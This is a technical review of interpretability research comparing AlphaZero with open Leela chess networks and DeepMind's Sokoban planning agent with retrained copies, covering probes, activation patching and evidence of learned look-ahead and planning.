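Each study used its own concepts, positions and scoring, so their numbers are not comparable. In both Leela and AlphaZero, simple concepts become readable before complex ones, but this may be true of most deep networks that play board games. If so, the shared pattern is only weak evidence that the two networks are similar.

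### Agreement that comes from chess itself

Even if Leela and AlphaZero had identical scores for every concept, they might agree only because both play chess. A player in check has very few legal moves, so any network that predicts good moves has to represent check. Recognising a threat of checkmate takes more steps than recognising check, so it should become readable later in almost any network.

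Two probes will also give similar readings because both were trained to match the same concept. Let $\rho_A$ and $\rho_L$ be the correlations of the AlphaZero and Leela readings with the concept's true value. If the two probes' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their readings is $\rho_A\rho_L$. Two probes that each have an $r^2$ of 0.8 would have readings with a correlation of 0.8, even if the networks had nothing in common except that both play chess.

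A more informative test is whether the probes make the same mistakes. The correlation that remains after removing the concept's true value is

$$\rho_{AL \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{AL} - \rho_A\,\rho_L}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_A^2)(1-\rho_L^2)}}$$

where $\rho_{AL}$ is the correlation between the two sets of readings. If $\rho_{AL}$ were 0.9 in this example, the result would be $(0.9 - 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5$, which would mean that the networks shared something beyond the concept itself. Some positions may be difficult for every probe, however, so researchers would need to run the same calculation with unrelated chess networks and see whether Leela's result is higher.

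Other controls test whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network learned. Lovering and colleagues rearranged the cells of the Hex board, moving every cell's contents in the same way for every position, and then trained new probes to predict the original concept. A probe that still succeeds is using regularities in the data that don't depend on what the network learned about Hex. Pointless concepts, like the five pawns on dark squares, provide a similar check. If probes predict them as accurately as important concepts, the network may just be preserving the board in a form that probes can read.

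None of these controls can establish that two networks perform the same computation. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations along a concept's direction in both networks and check whether the networks' moves and evaluations change in the same way, and only DeepMind can do this with AlphaZero.

Agreement between engines that comes from chess itself can still support the claim that a finding transfers to AlphaZero, but not a claim about mechanism. If convolutional networks, transformers and Stockfish's small network all encode a concept, AlphaZero very probably does too, regardless of how similar it is to Leela.

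### DeepMind's test, run on Leela

No published study appears to have tested a Leela network for DeepMind's full set of concepts with positions from the same source. Outsiders could do this with a T30 network. They would need the Stockfish 8 terms and the 116 custom concepts, which McGrath and colleagues list in their supplement. DeepMind's released data does not include its sample of positions, but a new random sample from ChessBase's archive should work as well, because sampling error is small with 30,000 test positions. Taking positions from complete games would also provide the real history that Leela uses as input.

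The computation is manageable. The activations of one T30 layer for 100,000 positions come to about 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Testing for the 116 custom concepts in the input and all 20 blocks of 12 saved networks would take about 29,000 probes.

The most informative results to compare would be those that chess does not obviously require. In AlphaZero, threats became less readable late in training, material became less readable in the later layers, and imbalance was no longer readable by the last block. If T30 showed all three changes and unrelated chess networks did not, that would be much stronger evidence that T30 resembles AlphaZero than agreement about check. DeepMind's supplement includes graphs for a second AlphaZero run, so researchers could see how much these patterns vary between runs of the original. Repeating the test on T82 would show which patterns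 also appear in a transformer.

DeepMind could make the comparison of mistakes possible without releasing AlphaZero's weights by publishing the test positions for each concept and the probe's reading on each position. Outsiders could also factorise T30's activations and look for patterns that respond to the same squares in the same positions as the patterns DeepMind has released for AlphaZero. This would extend the comparison to the later layers, where the listed concepts explain little.

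## Look-ahead inside Leela, and the evidence for it in AlphaZero

Concepts like check and material describe the current position, so a network can represent them without considering any future move. Evidence of look-ahead has to link a network's choice of move to possible future moves. Outside researchers have found such evidence in T82, the Leela transformer, by changing its activations while it runs. DeepMind's evidence for AlphaZero comes from probes alone and is much weaker.

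### A checkmate on h4

In Jenner and colleagues' example, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. T82 receives only the position before the sacrifice. If it looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about the rook's later move to h4.

Jenner and colleagues changed what stood on h6 so that T82 no longer favoured the knight move. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers h4 had the largest effect, and in the late layers g6 did. Information that the decision depends on seems to gather on h4, the square of the future checkmate, and later reach g6, the square of the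 immediate move.

The same pattern held on average over about 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that T82 gives it. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which is enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took whichever of the 61 remaining squares had the largest effect in each puzzle (leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination). These effects averaged 0.55, which takes 50% to only 37%. The comparison is a demanding one, because choosing the largest of 61 effects favours the other squares.

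Patching shows that the activations on h4 matter, but it doesn't reveal what information they hold. For that, the team trained a probe on pairs of squares. Let $t_1$ and $t_3$ be the destinations of the first and third moves, and $h_y$ the activations on square $y$. Apart from a constant that cancels out, the probe computes

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V h_{t_1}\right)$$

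where $U$ and $V$ are matrices that it learns. After layer 12, it found the third move's destination in 92% of the puzzles held back for testing. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the trained network must have done most of the work. An untrained network is a lenient comparison, though. A probe on a weaker trained network would show how much of the 92% comes from ordinary chess knowledge, such as which squares suit a rook.

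### The attention heads involved

To find the route that the information takes, Jenner and colleagues also patched the output of each of T82's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ attention weights, which set how much information moves from one square to another. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one for information moving from the third move's destination square to the first move's.

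In over 10% of puzzles, setting this one weight to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so T82 must have other ways to carry the information, or not need it in those positions.

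Other heads seem to help with the consequences of a future move. The team found 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they stopped the heads for the piece making that move from reading its destination square. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so that T82 could still register the move itself. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Doing the same with heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

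These results concern the policy head. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues add that the results also hold for the value head, probably because the two heads share a body. This makes a comparison with AlphaZero easier, since DeepMind's evidence is mainly about how the network evaluates positions.

### Which positions the result covers

The puzzles are far from typical chess positions. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if the weaker network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and T82 gave each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

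This selection favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The first and second moves go to the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where removing the single weight in L12H12 did less damage than removing all its other weights, the reverse of the overall result. The evidence for this head's role therefore comes mainly from sacrifices.

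To test whether the results depend on choosing puzzles that T82 solves, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on the 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer got right but the final output got wrong. A probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, removing the single weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing the others. T82 can evidently look ahead along the correct line and still play a different move. But these puzzles were also selected, because T82 had to be confident in the rest of the winning line after the first moves had been played.

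### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth turns. Cruz reused the 22,500 puzzles for lines of up to five moves, though the paper gives stricter thresholds for them (5% and 70% for the weaker network). Cruz assembled another 2,200 puzzles for lines of seven moves.

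The strength of the effect depended on where the pieces landed. Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move, repeating a digit when a piece lands on the same square as before. The knight sacrifice on g6 is labelled "112" because the first two moves end on g6 and the third on h4. In five-move puzzles, the fifth move's destination mattered most when the opponent had just captured on a different square.

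| Moves 3, 4 and 5 | Label | Effect of patching the fifth move's destination |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the player's piece, then the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves elsewhere, then the player captures that piece | 11233 | Very small |

The third move followed the same order, and Cruz infers that T82 handles near and distant moves with similar mechanisms. The effect fades with distance. Patching the seventh move's destination square had a small effect, and a probe predicted that square only slightly better than on an untrained network. Seven moves therefore seems close to T82's limit.

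The heads involved also vary with the line of play. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17 mattered more in long lines that did not. When the first three moves all had different destinations, patching any single head had little effect. Even a single network may therefore have several look-ahead mechanisms.

The opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Probes predicted their destinations accurately, but patching a square where only the opponent lands had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious.

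Cruz also tested whether T82 considers more than one line. From about four million Lichess puzzles, Cruz selected 609 in which T82 gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and gave the next two moves in both lines at least 70%. Patching the third move's destination square in one line often made T82 more likely to choose the other line. Cruz concludes that T82 considers several sequences of moves. The published plots cover four groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

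This is good evidence that T82 represents two lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them internally. The policy head gives moves A and B scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and turns them into probabilities so that

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \ell_A - \ell_B$$

If patching removes support for B, $\ell_B$ falls and A becomes more likely, even if the network computed the two scores separately. In these puzzles, L12H12 seemed to process each line separately. To find out whether the lines interact, researchers could patch line B and check whether the raw score $\ell_A$ changes. Until someone does this, the evidence supports look-ahead along more than one line, but not search in the sense of comparing lines before the output.

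Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. T82 might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces calls for a sacrifice followed by a move to h4. This would still be look-ahead as defined here, since information about the later move affects the choice of the first, but it might fail in arrangements that are rare in the training games.

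### DeepMind's evidence for AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for whether the opponent threatens mate in one against the side to move. Unlike most concepts, this one kept getting easier to decode in later layers, and they conclude that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded". They did not set out to study look-ahead.

Their other result comes from a probe's mistakes. They trained the probe on AlphaZero's tenth block to predict the total score from Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, then looked at the worst 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could recapture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

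McGrath and colleagues explain this by how the two programs search. When Stockfish reaches an exchange of pieces, it searches further until the exchange is over, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to anticipate captures. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange and ask the network for a value. The network therefore has to encode "some minimal form of look ahead", or it would count a queen that is about to disappear. (They describe AlphaZero's simulations as running to a fixed depth. Its search paths actually vary in length, but the explanation works as long as some end in the middle of an exchange.)

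The explanation is plausible, but neither result shows that AlphaZero's network represents a particular future move. A network can detect a threat of checkmate from the attacked squares around the king. It can also value a position more highly whenever an enemy queen can be captured, without working out what happens afterwards. Either ability would help it anticipate the next move without anything like T82's link between g6 and h4.

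Both results are also correlational, so AlphaZero might not use this information. It probably does use information about a queen that White can capture, because its value head is trained to predict who will win, but McGrath and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

A further problem is that the team noticed the pattern in the 12 positions after selecting the largest errors. If the network usually allows for the loss of the queen, the probe should also overrate White in most other positions where White can recapture the queen. DeepMind could check this by comparing the probe's average error in all such positions with its average error in similar positions where the queen is safe.

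The evidence from the two networks barely overlaps. The AlphaZero results concern the opponent's threats and an available recapture. In T82, patching the opponent's squares had little direct effect, and a future move mattered least when it was a recapture. DeepMind's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the findings on sacrifices.

DeepMind's later search for new concepts in AlphaZero did not test whether the network anticipates later positions from the starting one either, because Schut and colleagues fed it each position in a line of play separately.

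### How much carries over to AlphaZero

The three studies of T82 show that a chess network can learn look-ahead. As evidence of how often networks learn it, they count as only one training run, because they examined the same network or a lightly fine-tuned version of it. They show that the result holds for different puzzles, longer lines and the original network's real inputs, but not that another network would learn to do the same.

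Look-ahead in AlphaZero is still plausible, because its policy head also learns to reproduce the results of a search and its value head has to judge positions in the middle of an exchange. The main reason for doubt is its convolutional architecture. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, argue that convolutions handle chess's long-range interactions poorly because each one covers a small area. Every block that AlphaZero uses to carry information across the board leaves fewer for working out the consequences of that information. AlphaZero might therefore look fewer moves ahead than T82, or look ahead mostly when the relevant squares are close together.

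Claims about how T82 looks ahead can't carry over in detail, because AlphaZero has no attention heads. At most, AlphaZero might share the broad pattern, in which information about a later move gathers on certain squares and then influences the first move.

### A test on a convolutional Leela network

Outsiders could settle much of the uncertainty about architecture by testing for look-ahead in T30, an older Leela series with 20 convolutional blocks, like AlphaZero. No published study appears to have done this. The experiments on T82 would need the following changes to work on T30.

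| Experiment on T82 | Version for T30 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one square | Patch one square, then the 3×3 area around it | Areas of the same size elsewhere |
| Remove one attention weight | Patch one square's influence on another | Other squares at the same distance, and the reverse direction |
| Patch one head | Patch one channel | Other channels, tested on separate puzzles |
| Probe pairs of squares | Use the same probe | An untrained network and a weaker trained one |

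To compare T30 and T82 on the same positions, researchers should use puzzles that both networks solve and the weaker network does not. Half of the puzzles should be sacrifices. Researchers should also group the puzzles by the distance between the destination squares of the first and third moves. If convolutions make look-ahead harder, the effect should shrink with distance more in T30 than in T82.

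As with T82, an altered position has no real history to give T30. One solution is to make the same alteration in all eight positions that T30 receives, wherever the rules allow. Another is to fine-tune T30 to work without a history, as Jenner and colleagues did with T82.

Patching single squares is straightforward, but the researchers should check the starting square of each future move as well as its destination, because AlphaZero scores moves at their starting squares. They should also patch small areas, because convolutions mix information between neighbouring squares. A copy of the information on h4 may survive on h3 or g4 and hide the effect of patching h4 alone. With 64 squares and 20 blocks, testing 5,000 puzzles one square at a time takes 6.4 million runs of the network. At roughly three billion operations per run, one modern graphics card could finish in less than a day.

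The hardest part to replace is the removal of a single attention weight, which isolates what one square receives from another. A convolutional network has no such weight, but researchers can isolate the same influence by patching twice. Let $x$ be the activations before a certain block in the original puzzle, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the same activations with only h4 replaced from the altered position. Run the next block, $F$, on both, then combine the results:

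$$z_i = \begin{cases} F_i(\tilde{x}) & \text{if } i = \text{g6} \\ F_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rest of the network then runs on $z$. Any fall in the correct move's log odds must come from what g6 received from h4 in that block. One block is enough here because it contains two convolutions and the squares are two steps apart. For squares $d$ steps apart, $F$ must cover at least $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ blocks. The same procedure works on T82, with a transformer layer in place of the block, so researchers can first confirm that it detects the known information transfer in layer 12.

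Patching individual channels could then identify which parts of T30 carry the information. There is a precedent in Leela Zero, the convolutional Go network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) found channels that keep an interpretable meaning through much of the network. It also found a very small set of components that causally determine how the network evaluates ladders, which are chains of forced moves that can run across the whole board. This shows that causal experiments of this kind work on a network much like AlphaZero's, though it doesn't prove that Leela Zero represents the later moves of a ladder.

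Some of the software already exists, including lczerolens, an open library for interpreting chess networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post named after Jenner and colleagues' paper, aims to reproduce their findings with this library.

A convincing positive result would need to show a large effect at the third move's square, a measurable transfer from there to the first move's square, and both effects in puzzles without sacrifices. It would prove that a network with AlphaZero's architecture can learn look-ahead. Most of the remaining doubt would then be about differences in training and chance variation between runs. Finding the same result in a second, separately trained convolutional network would reduce the doubt about chance.

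A negative result in T30 would count against look-ahead in AlphaZero only if the same methods detected look-ahead in T82 on the same puzzles. Even then, the information in T30 might be spread over too many squares for these patches to remove. If larger patches and more flexible probes also found no look-ahead on puzzles that T30 reliably solves, then convolutional networks most likely find such moves in some other way, and AlphaZero probably does too.

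## How the retrained Sokoban agents differ from DeepMind's

The open copies of DeepMind's Sokoban agent are much closer to the original than those of its chess agent. Two research teams have trained networks with nearly the same architecture as the original on puzzle levels that DeepMind released. The copies differ from the original mostly in training length, training settings, random seed, and any training choices that DeepMind's paper left out.

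### How the agent computes a move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the architecture. One round of updates to all three of DRC(3,3)'s ConvLSTM layers is a *tick*, and a move goes as follows:

1. A convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each of its 10×10 squares.
2. Layer 1 updates its memory and passes its output to layer 2, which does the same and passes its own output to layer 3.
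3. Layer 3's output goes back to layer 1 through a *top-down connection*, and the next tick begins.
4. After three ticks, a small ordinary network reads layer 3's output together with the encoded board. It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

The memory carries over to the next move, so the agent can continue a computation that it has already started. In tick $n$, layer $d$ updates its memory $c_d$ and its output $h_d$ by

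$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + g \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gates $f$, $g$ and $o$ have values between 0 and 1. They set how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content $u$ it adds and how much of the result it outputs. The layer computes all four from 3×3 convolutions over the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below.

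Each update can move information by one square, so the nine updates in a move are enough to cross the 8×8 area inside the outer walls. The network also has a shortcut, *pool-and-inject*, which takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a mixture of them back to every square at the next tick. When Guez and colleagues removed it, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good. Without the top-down connection, results varied more between runs and were slightly worse.

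### DeepMind's evidence of planning

DeepMind's Boxoban levels each have four boxes and come in three sets. The *unfiltered* set has 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. For the *medium* set, Guez and colleagues kept levels that a one-layer DRC failed ten times with its memory wiped before every move. The *hard* set has 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) failed ten times. "Medium" and "hard" therefore describe difficulty for a DRC, which may differ from difficulty for people.

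The agent receives 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off. Each step costs 0.01, and an episode ends after 120 steps. The training method, IMPALA, has 200 copies of the agent playing while a central program adjusts the weights in the direction

$$(R_t - v_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward that followed action $a_t$, $v_\theta$ is the reward the network predicted, and $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability it gave the action. The rule makes actions that turn out better than predicted more likely, and it has no explicit term for planning.

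After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels, and a large network without memory (a ResNet) solved 96%. DRC(3,3)'s solve rate fell by only 3.5% on unfamiliar levels with seven boxes instead of four, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1), the one-layer version.

In the best-known result, Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. These *thinking steps* give the network more ticks to process the same picture. The solve rate on medium levels rose by about 5%, while an LSTM without the grid structure did not improve.

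All of this evidence is behavioural. Guez and colleagues call their approach "behaviourist" and define planning by what an agent can do, whatever the mechanism. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that complex learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour. Researchers can only distinguish planning from such rules by examining the network's activations.

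### The two retrainings

For *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave trained DRC(3,3) for 2.003 billion steps at FAR AI, a research organisation in California. They built on Cleanba, an open implementation of IMPALA, and released their training code and the trained networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses their DRC(3,3) instead of training a new one.

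Bush and colleagues also used IMPALA but trained their agent for 250 million steps, an eighth as many. No public copy of their network is known. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both papers, so the teams were not completely independent, though their training setups differ in several ways.

| Setting | DeepMind | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 80×80 colour pixels | 10×10 colour pixels, one per square | 8×8 squares, each labelled with one of seven types |
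| Actions | Five | Four moves | Four moves or staying still |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Time limit | 120 steps | Random, 91–120 | Random, 115–120 |
| Weight on long-term returns ($\lambda$) | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | Not given |
| Parameters | 2.04 million (probably a misprint) | 1.29 million | Not given |

Some of the apparent differences are not real. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues confirmed with DeepMind's researchers that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the published parameter counts are typos. They also set $\epsilon$, a small constant in the Adam training algorithm, to 1/640 of DeepMind's value. DeepMind's version sums the loss over the $32 \times 20 = 640$ steps in each batch, while the retrained version averages it, which makes the gradients 640 times smaller. Dividing both the gradients and $\epsilon$ by 640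 leaves Adam's updates unchanged.

The tenfold difference in the cost per step looks more serious, because it could discourage an agent from taking time to plan. But all three teams also discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma = 0.97$ per step, which makes any delay expensive. Suppose that a level takes 30 steps, the median solution length for the training levels, and that the agent first wastes six. With a cost of $p$ per step, the delay lowers the value of finishing the level by

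$$\left(\gamma^{30} - \gamma^{36}\right)\left(10 + \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This comes to 0.69 for $p = 0.01$ and 0.89 for $p = 0.1$. Delaying the rewards for individual boxes adds the same amount to both. The larger penalty increases the loss from waiting by less than a third.

The architectures also differ slightly. In DeepMind's pool-and-inject, a linear layer mixes the pooled values of all the channels and gives every square the same result. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues combine the mean and maximum within each channel, which needs only 64 weights per layer. Bush and colleagues describe a version that gives every square its own mixture, which needs 131,072. DeepMind's agent eventually did just as well without this component, so the change probably wouldn't show up in solve rates. But someone tracing how distant squares influence each other could find different routes in the two copies.

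### How closely the results match

| | DeepMind | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 billion for the solve rates below | 2.003 billion | 250 million |
| Unfiltered levels solved | 99% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Medium levels solved | 91.5%* | 76.6% | Shown in a graph |
| Hard levels solved | 80%* | 42.8% | Shown in a graph |
| Gain on medium levels from thinking steps | About 5 points, up to ten steps | 4.7 points, six steps | Shown in a graph, up to five steps† |

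\* DeepMind trained these agents on medium levels, so their results are not comparable with those of the retrained agents. The hard-level figure is also for a different architecture, DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs one tick per move.

† Not directly comparable, because the agent had much less training and Bush and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 levels.

Both teams that retrained the agents used only unfiltered levels, so comparing their agents with DeepMind's figures for medium and hard levels might make them seem much weaker than they are. Learning curves give a fairer comparison. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues extracted DeepMind's curves from its paper and compared them with five runs of their own. The curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with DeepMind's.

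Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' runs of DRC(1,1) did not match DeepMind's. Their performance swung widely, and the team left the problem for future work. Something in their training recipe must therefore differ from DeepMind's in a way that matters for the smaller network. The difference might not affect DRC(3,3), or it might affect it without changing the solve rate. They also describe the replication as challenging. An earlier DRC(3,3) that Chung and colleagues trained as a baseline for another project learned considerably more slowly than DeepMind's and peaked lower.

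The 99% on unfiltered levels is a weak test of similarity because it is so close to the maximum. Between one and two billion steps, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' agent improved from 99.2% to 99.3% on these levels, but from 70.4% to 76.6% on medium ones. Solve rates can also fail to separate quite different networks. Their DRC(3,3) after 100 million steps and their ResNet after a billion both solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and they solved 47.9% and 50.0% of medium levels. (The two were further apart later in training, at 66.6% and 59.4%, when both solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels.)

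The gain from thinking steps is a more specific test, because a ResNet has no memory, so it cannot use the extra time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured the gain on 50,000 medium levels. Their agent has no action for staying still, so they gave it thinking steps by repeatedly showing it the first picture before letting it move. The solve rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3% after six steps, and more steps did not help. They put DeepMind's gain at 4.5 points, close to their own 4.7.

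That average combines gains and losses. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.87% of levels that it failed without them and failed 2.23% that it solved without them. It also finished 19% of levels faster and 5% more slowly. On the newly solved levels, it took longer to place the first three boxes and less time to place the last. This suggests that, without the extra steps, it often pushes the nearest box too soon and blocks another. DeepMind published no such breakdown, so it is unknown whether its agents improved for the same reason.

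### Pacing and waiting

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also found that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. Circling loses reward but seems to give the agent time to compute. About 75% of these early circles disappeared after six thinking steps. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

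DeepMind's agent may not pace as the retrained agents do. It had five actions, and the fifth was presumably to stay still, so it could have waited instead. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested this by training new agents for 800 million steps with an action for staying still. When the penalty for staying still was smaller than the penalty for moving, staying still replaced much of the pacing. When the penalties were equal, as DeepMind's published reward implies, the agents had less reason to switch.

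The more general claim, that the agent delays when it needs more computation, is more likely to hold for the original. Guez and colleagues put videos of their trained agents online. Researchers could check any that show Sokoban for pacing or waiting, but a few videos would not be enough to tell how common either is.

### What the match supports

DeepMind measured directly how much its agent benefits from extra time, so the retrained agents are needed only to explain why it benefits. If researchers find that a copy stores a plan and improves it during thinking steps, the same explanation is a good candidate for the original, which has almost the same structure and shows an effect of almost the same size.

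The probability $w$ from the earlier calculation, that the original belongs to the same population as the copies, can be much higher here than for AlphaZero and Leela's transformer. Both teams also trained several runs, so researchers can compare the gap between teams with the variation between seeds. So far they have done this only for solve rates. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained five runs of each architecture but chose one DRC(3,3) for their main analysis, and how much the five networks differ in the way they compute moves remains largely unexplored.

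Matching behaviour is weaker evidence of matching mechanisms. Bali and colleagues found that changing a language model's training algorithm can alter its components while barely affecting its performance. DeepMind's agent and the best-trained copy differ in the value of $\lambda$, in the weight of the value loss and in the form of the input. DeepMind's published settings also leave out some details, such as how it initialised the network's weights.

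*Pacing outside the box*, a blog post about the retrained agent, overstates the result when it claims to have "replicated the mesa-optimizer" that DeepMind found. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. DeepMind found behaviour that suggests planning, and the team replicated only that behaviour.

Researchers could repeat more of DeepMind's tests with little effort. For example, they could run the released network on levels with five, six and seven boxes and compare its losses with the 3.5% that DeepMind reported. Neither retraining paper appears to give these figures.

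### Whether an undertrained copy could plan differently

Bush and colleagues' agent had far less training than the others, but the available checkpoints (networks saved during training) suggest that planning appears early enough for this not to be a serious problem. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' agent already gained substantially from thinking steps after 70 million training steps. Bush and colleagues saved their network every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that the gain appeared over the same period as the internal signs of planning. At 250 million steps, their agent was well past this stage.

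Their measure of the gain is flawed, however, because it counts the medium levels that each checkpoint solved only with thinking steps but doesn't subtract those it solved only without them. Any change in behaviour would raise this count, even if thinking didn't help overall. For Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' agent, the same measure would give 6.87% instead of the net gain of 4.64%. The net gain for each checkpoint would be a better test.

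Planning also keeps changing after it appears. In the longer training run, the gain on hard levels grew until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while the gain on medium levels slowly shrank. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent learns better rules of thumb for easier levels and becomes better at judging when to pace. If so, an agent with less training might use the same kind of plan but start moving before the plan is ready. Because the gain changes during training, two agents can also have the same gain at different stages, so the match between 4.5 and 4.7 points is weaker evidence that the agents are alike.

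Bush and colleagues designed 200 "Cutoff" levels that could help settle this. In each, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Their agent solved none of the levels when it moved immediately, but it solved the vast majority after thinking steps.

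Researchers could give similar levels to Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' released agent. If it also failed without thinking steps, an eightfold increase in training would have done little to prevent this kind of hasty mistake. If it succeeded, they could examine whether it forms the plan faster, paces before acting or has learned to recognise the trap, and then repeat the test on a copy whose training stopped at 250 million steps. That copy would need to come from the same training code, because comparing the released agent directly with Bush and colleagues' agent would mix the effect of training length with the effects of different input, reward and pooling.

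## Plans found inside the retrained Sokoban agents

An agent that solves more levels when given extra time is probably computing something in that time, and researchers with a retrained copy can look for it in the activations. Bush and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, did this with a DRC(3,3) they had trained (the Cambridge agent). In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the DRC(3,3) that their team at FAR AI had trained (the FAR AI agent). Both teams found a plan, and the FAR AI team later worked out much of how the network builds it.

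### An arrow on every square

A DRC's memory is a grid laid out like the board, so it could store a plan as an arrow on each square. Bush and colleagues looked for two kinds of arrow. One gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the other the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or "never".

Their probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores at one square, $g_{x,y}$, and computes a score for each of the five options:

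$$\ell_k = w_k^{\top} g_{x,y}$$

The option with the highest score is the prediction, and the correct answer is whatever the agent went on to do. Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting that. The team therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct ($P$) with the share of true cases that it finds ($R$):

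$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In all three layers, the probes' scores, averaged over the five options, were far better than those of similar probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input greatly improved the raw-board probes but made little difference to those trained on activations. The network therefore seems to store most of what it has computed about a square in the activations at that square.

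Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on all three layers together, using Boxoban's hard levels and skipping the first five moves of each. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, and the agent probe had 72.3%. The box probe also predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 moves before they happened. Their agent probe differs slightly from the Cambridge one because it predicts the direction in which the agent will leave a square.

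### How the plan changes with time

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the plan matched the agent's later behaviour better over the ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in the FAR AI agent, and found that the chains of arrows leading away from the boxes grew longer.

The agent also needs more time when it has to look further ahead. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor in levels like their Cutoff ones, where a hasty first push blocks the way. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels. In their examples, arrows spread back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changed once the arrows reached the entrance.

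Plans in other examples grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places during a single tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, which starts from both ends and meets in the middle. These examples come from hand-made levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

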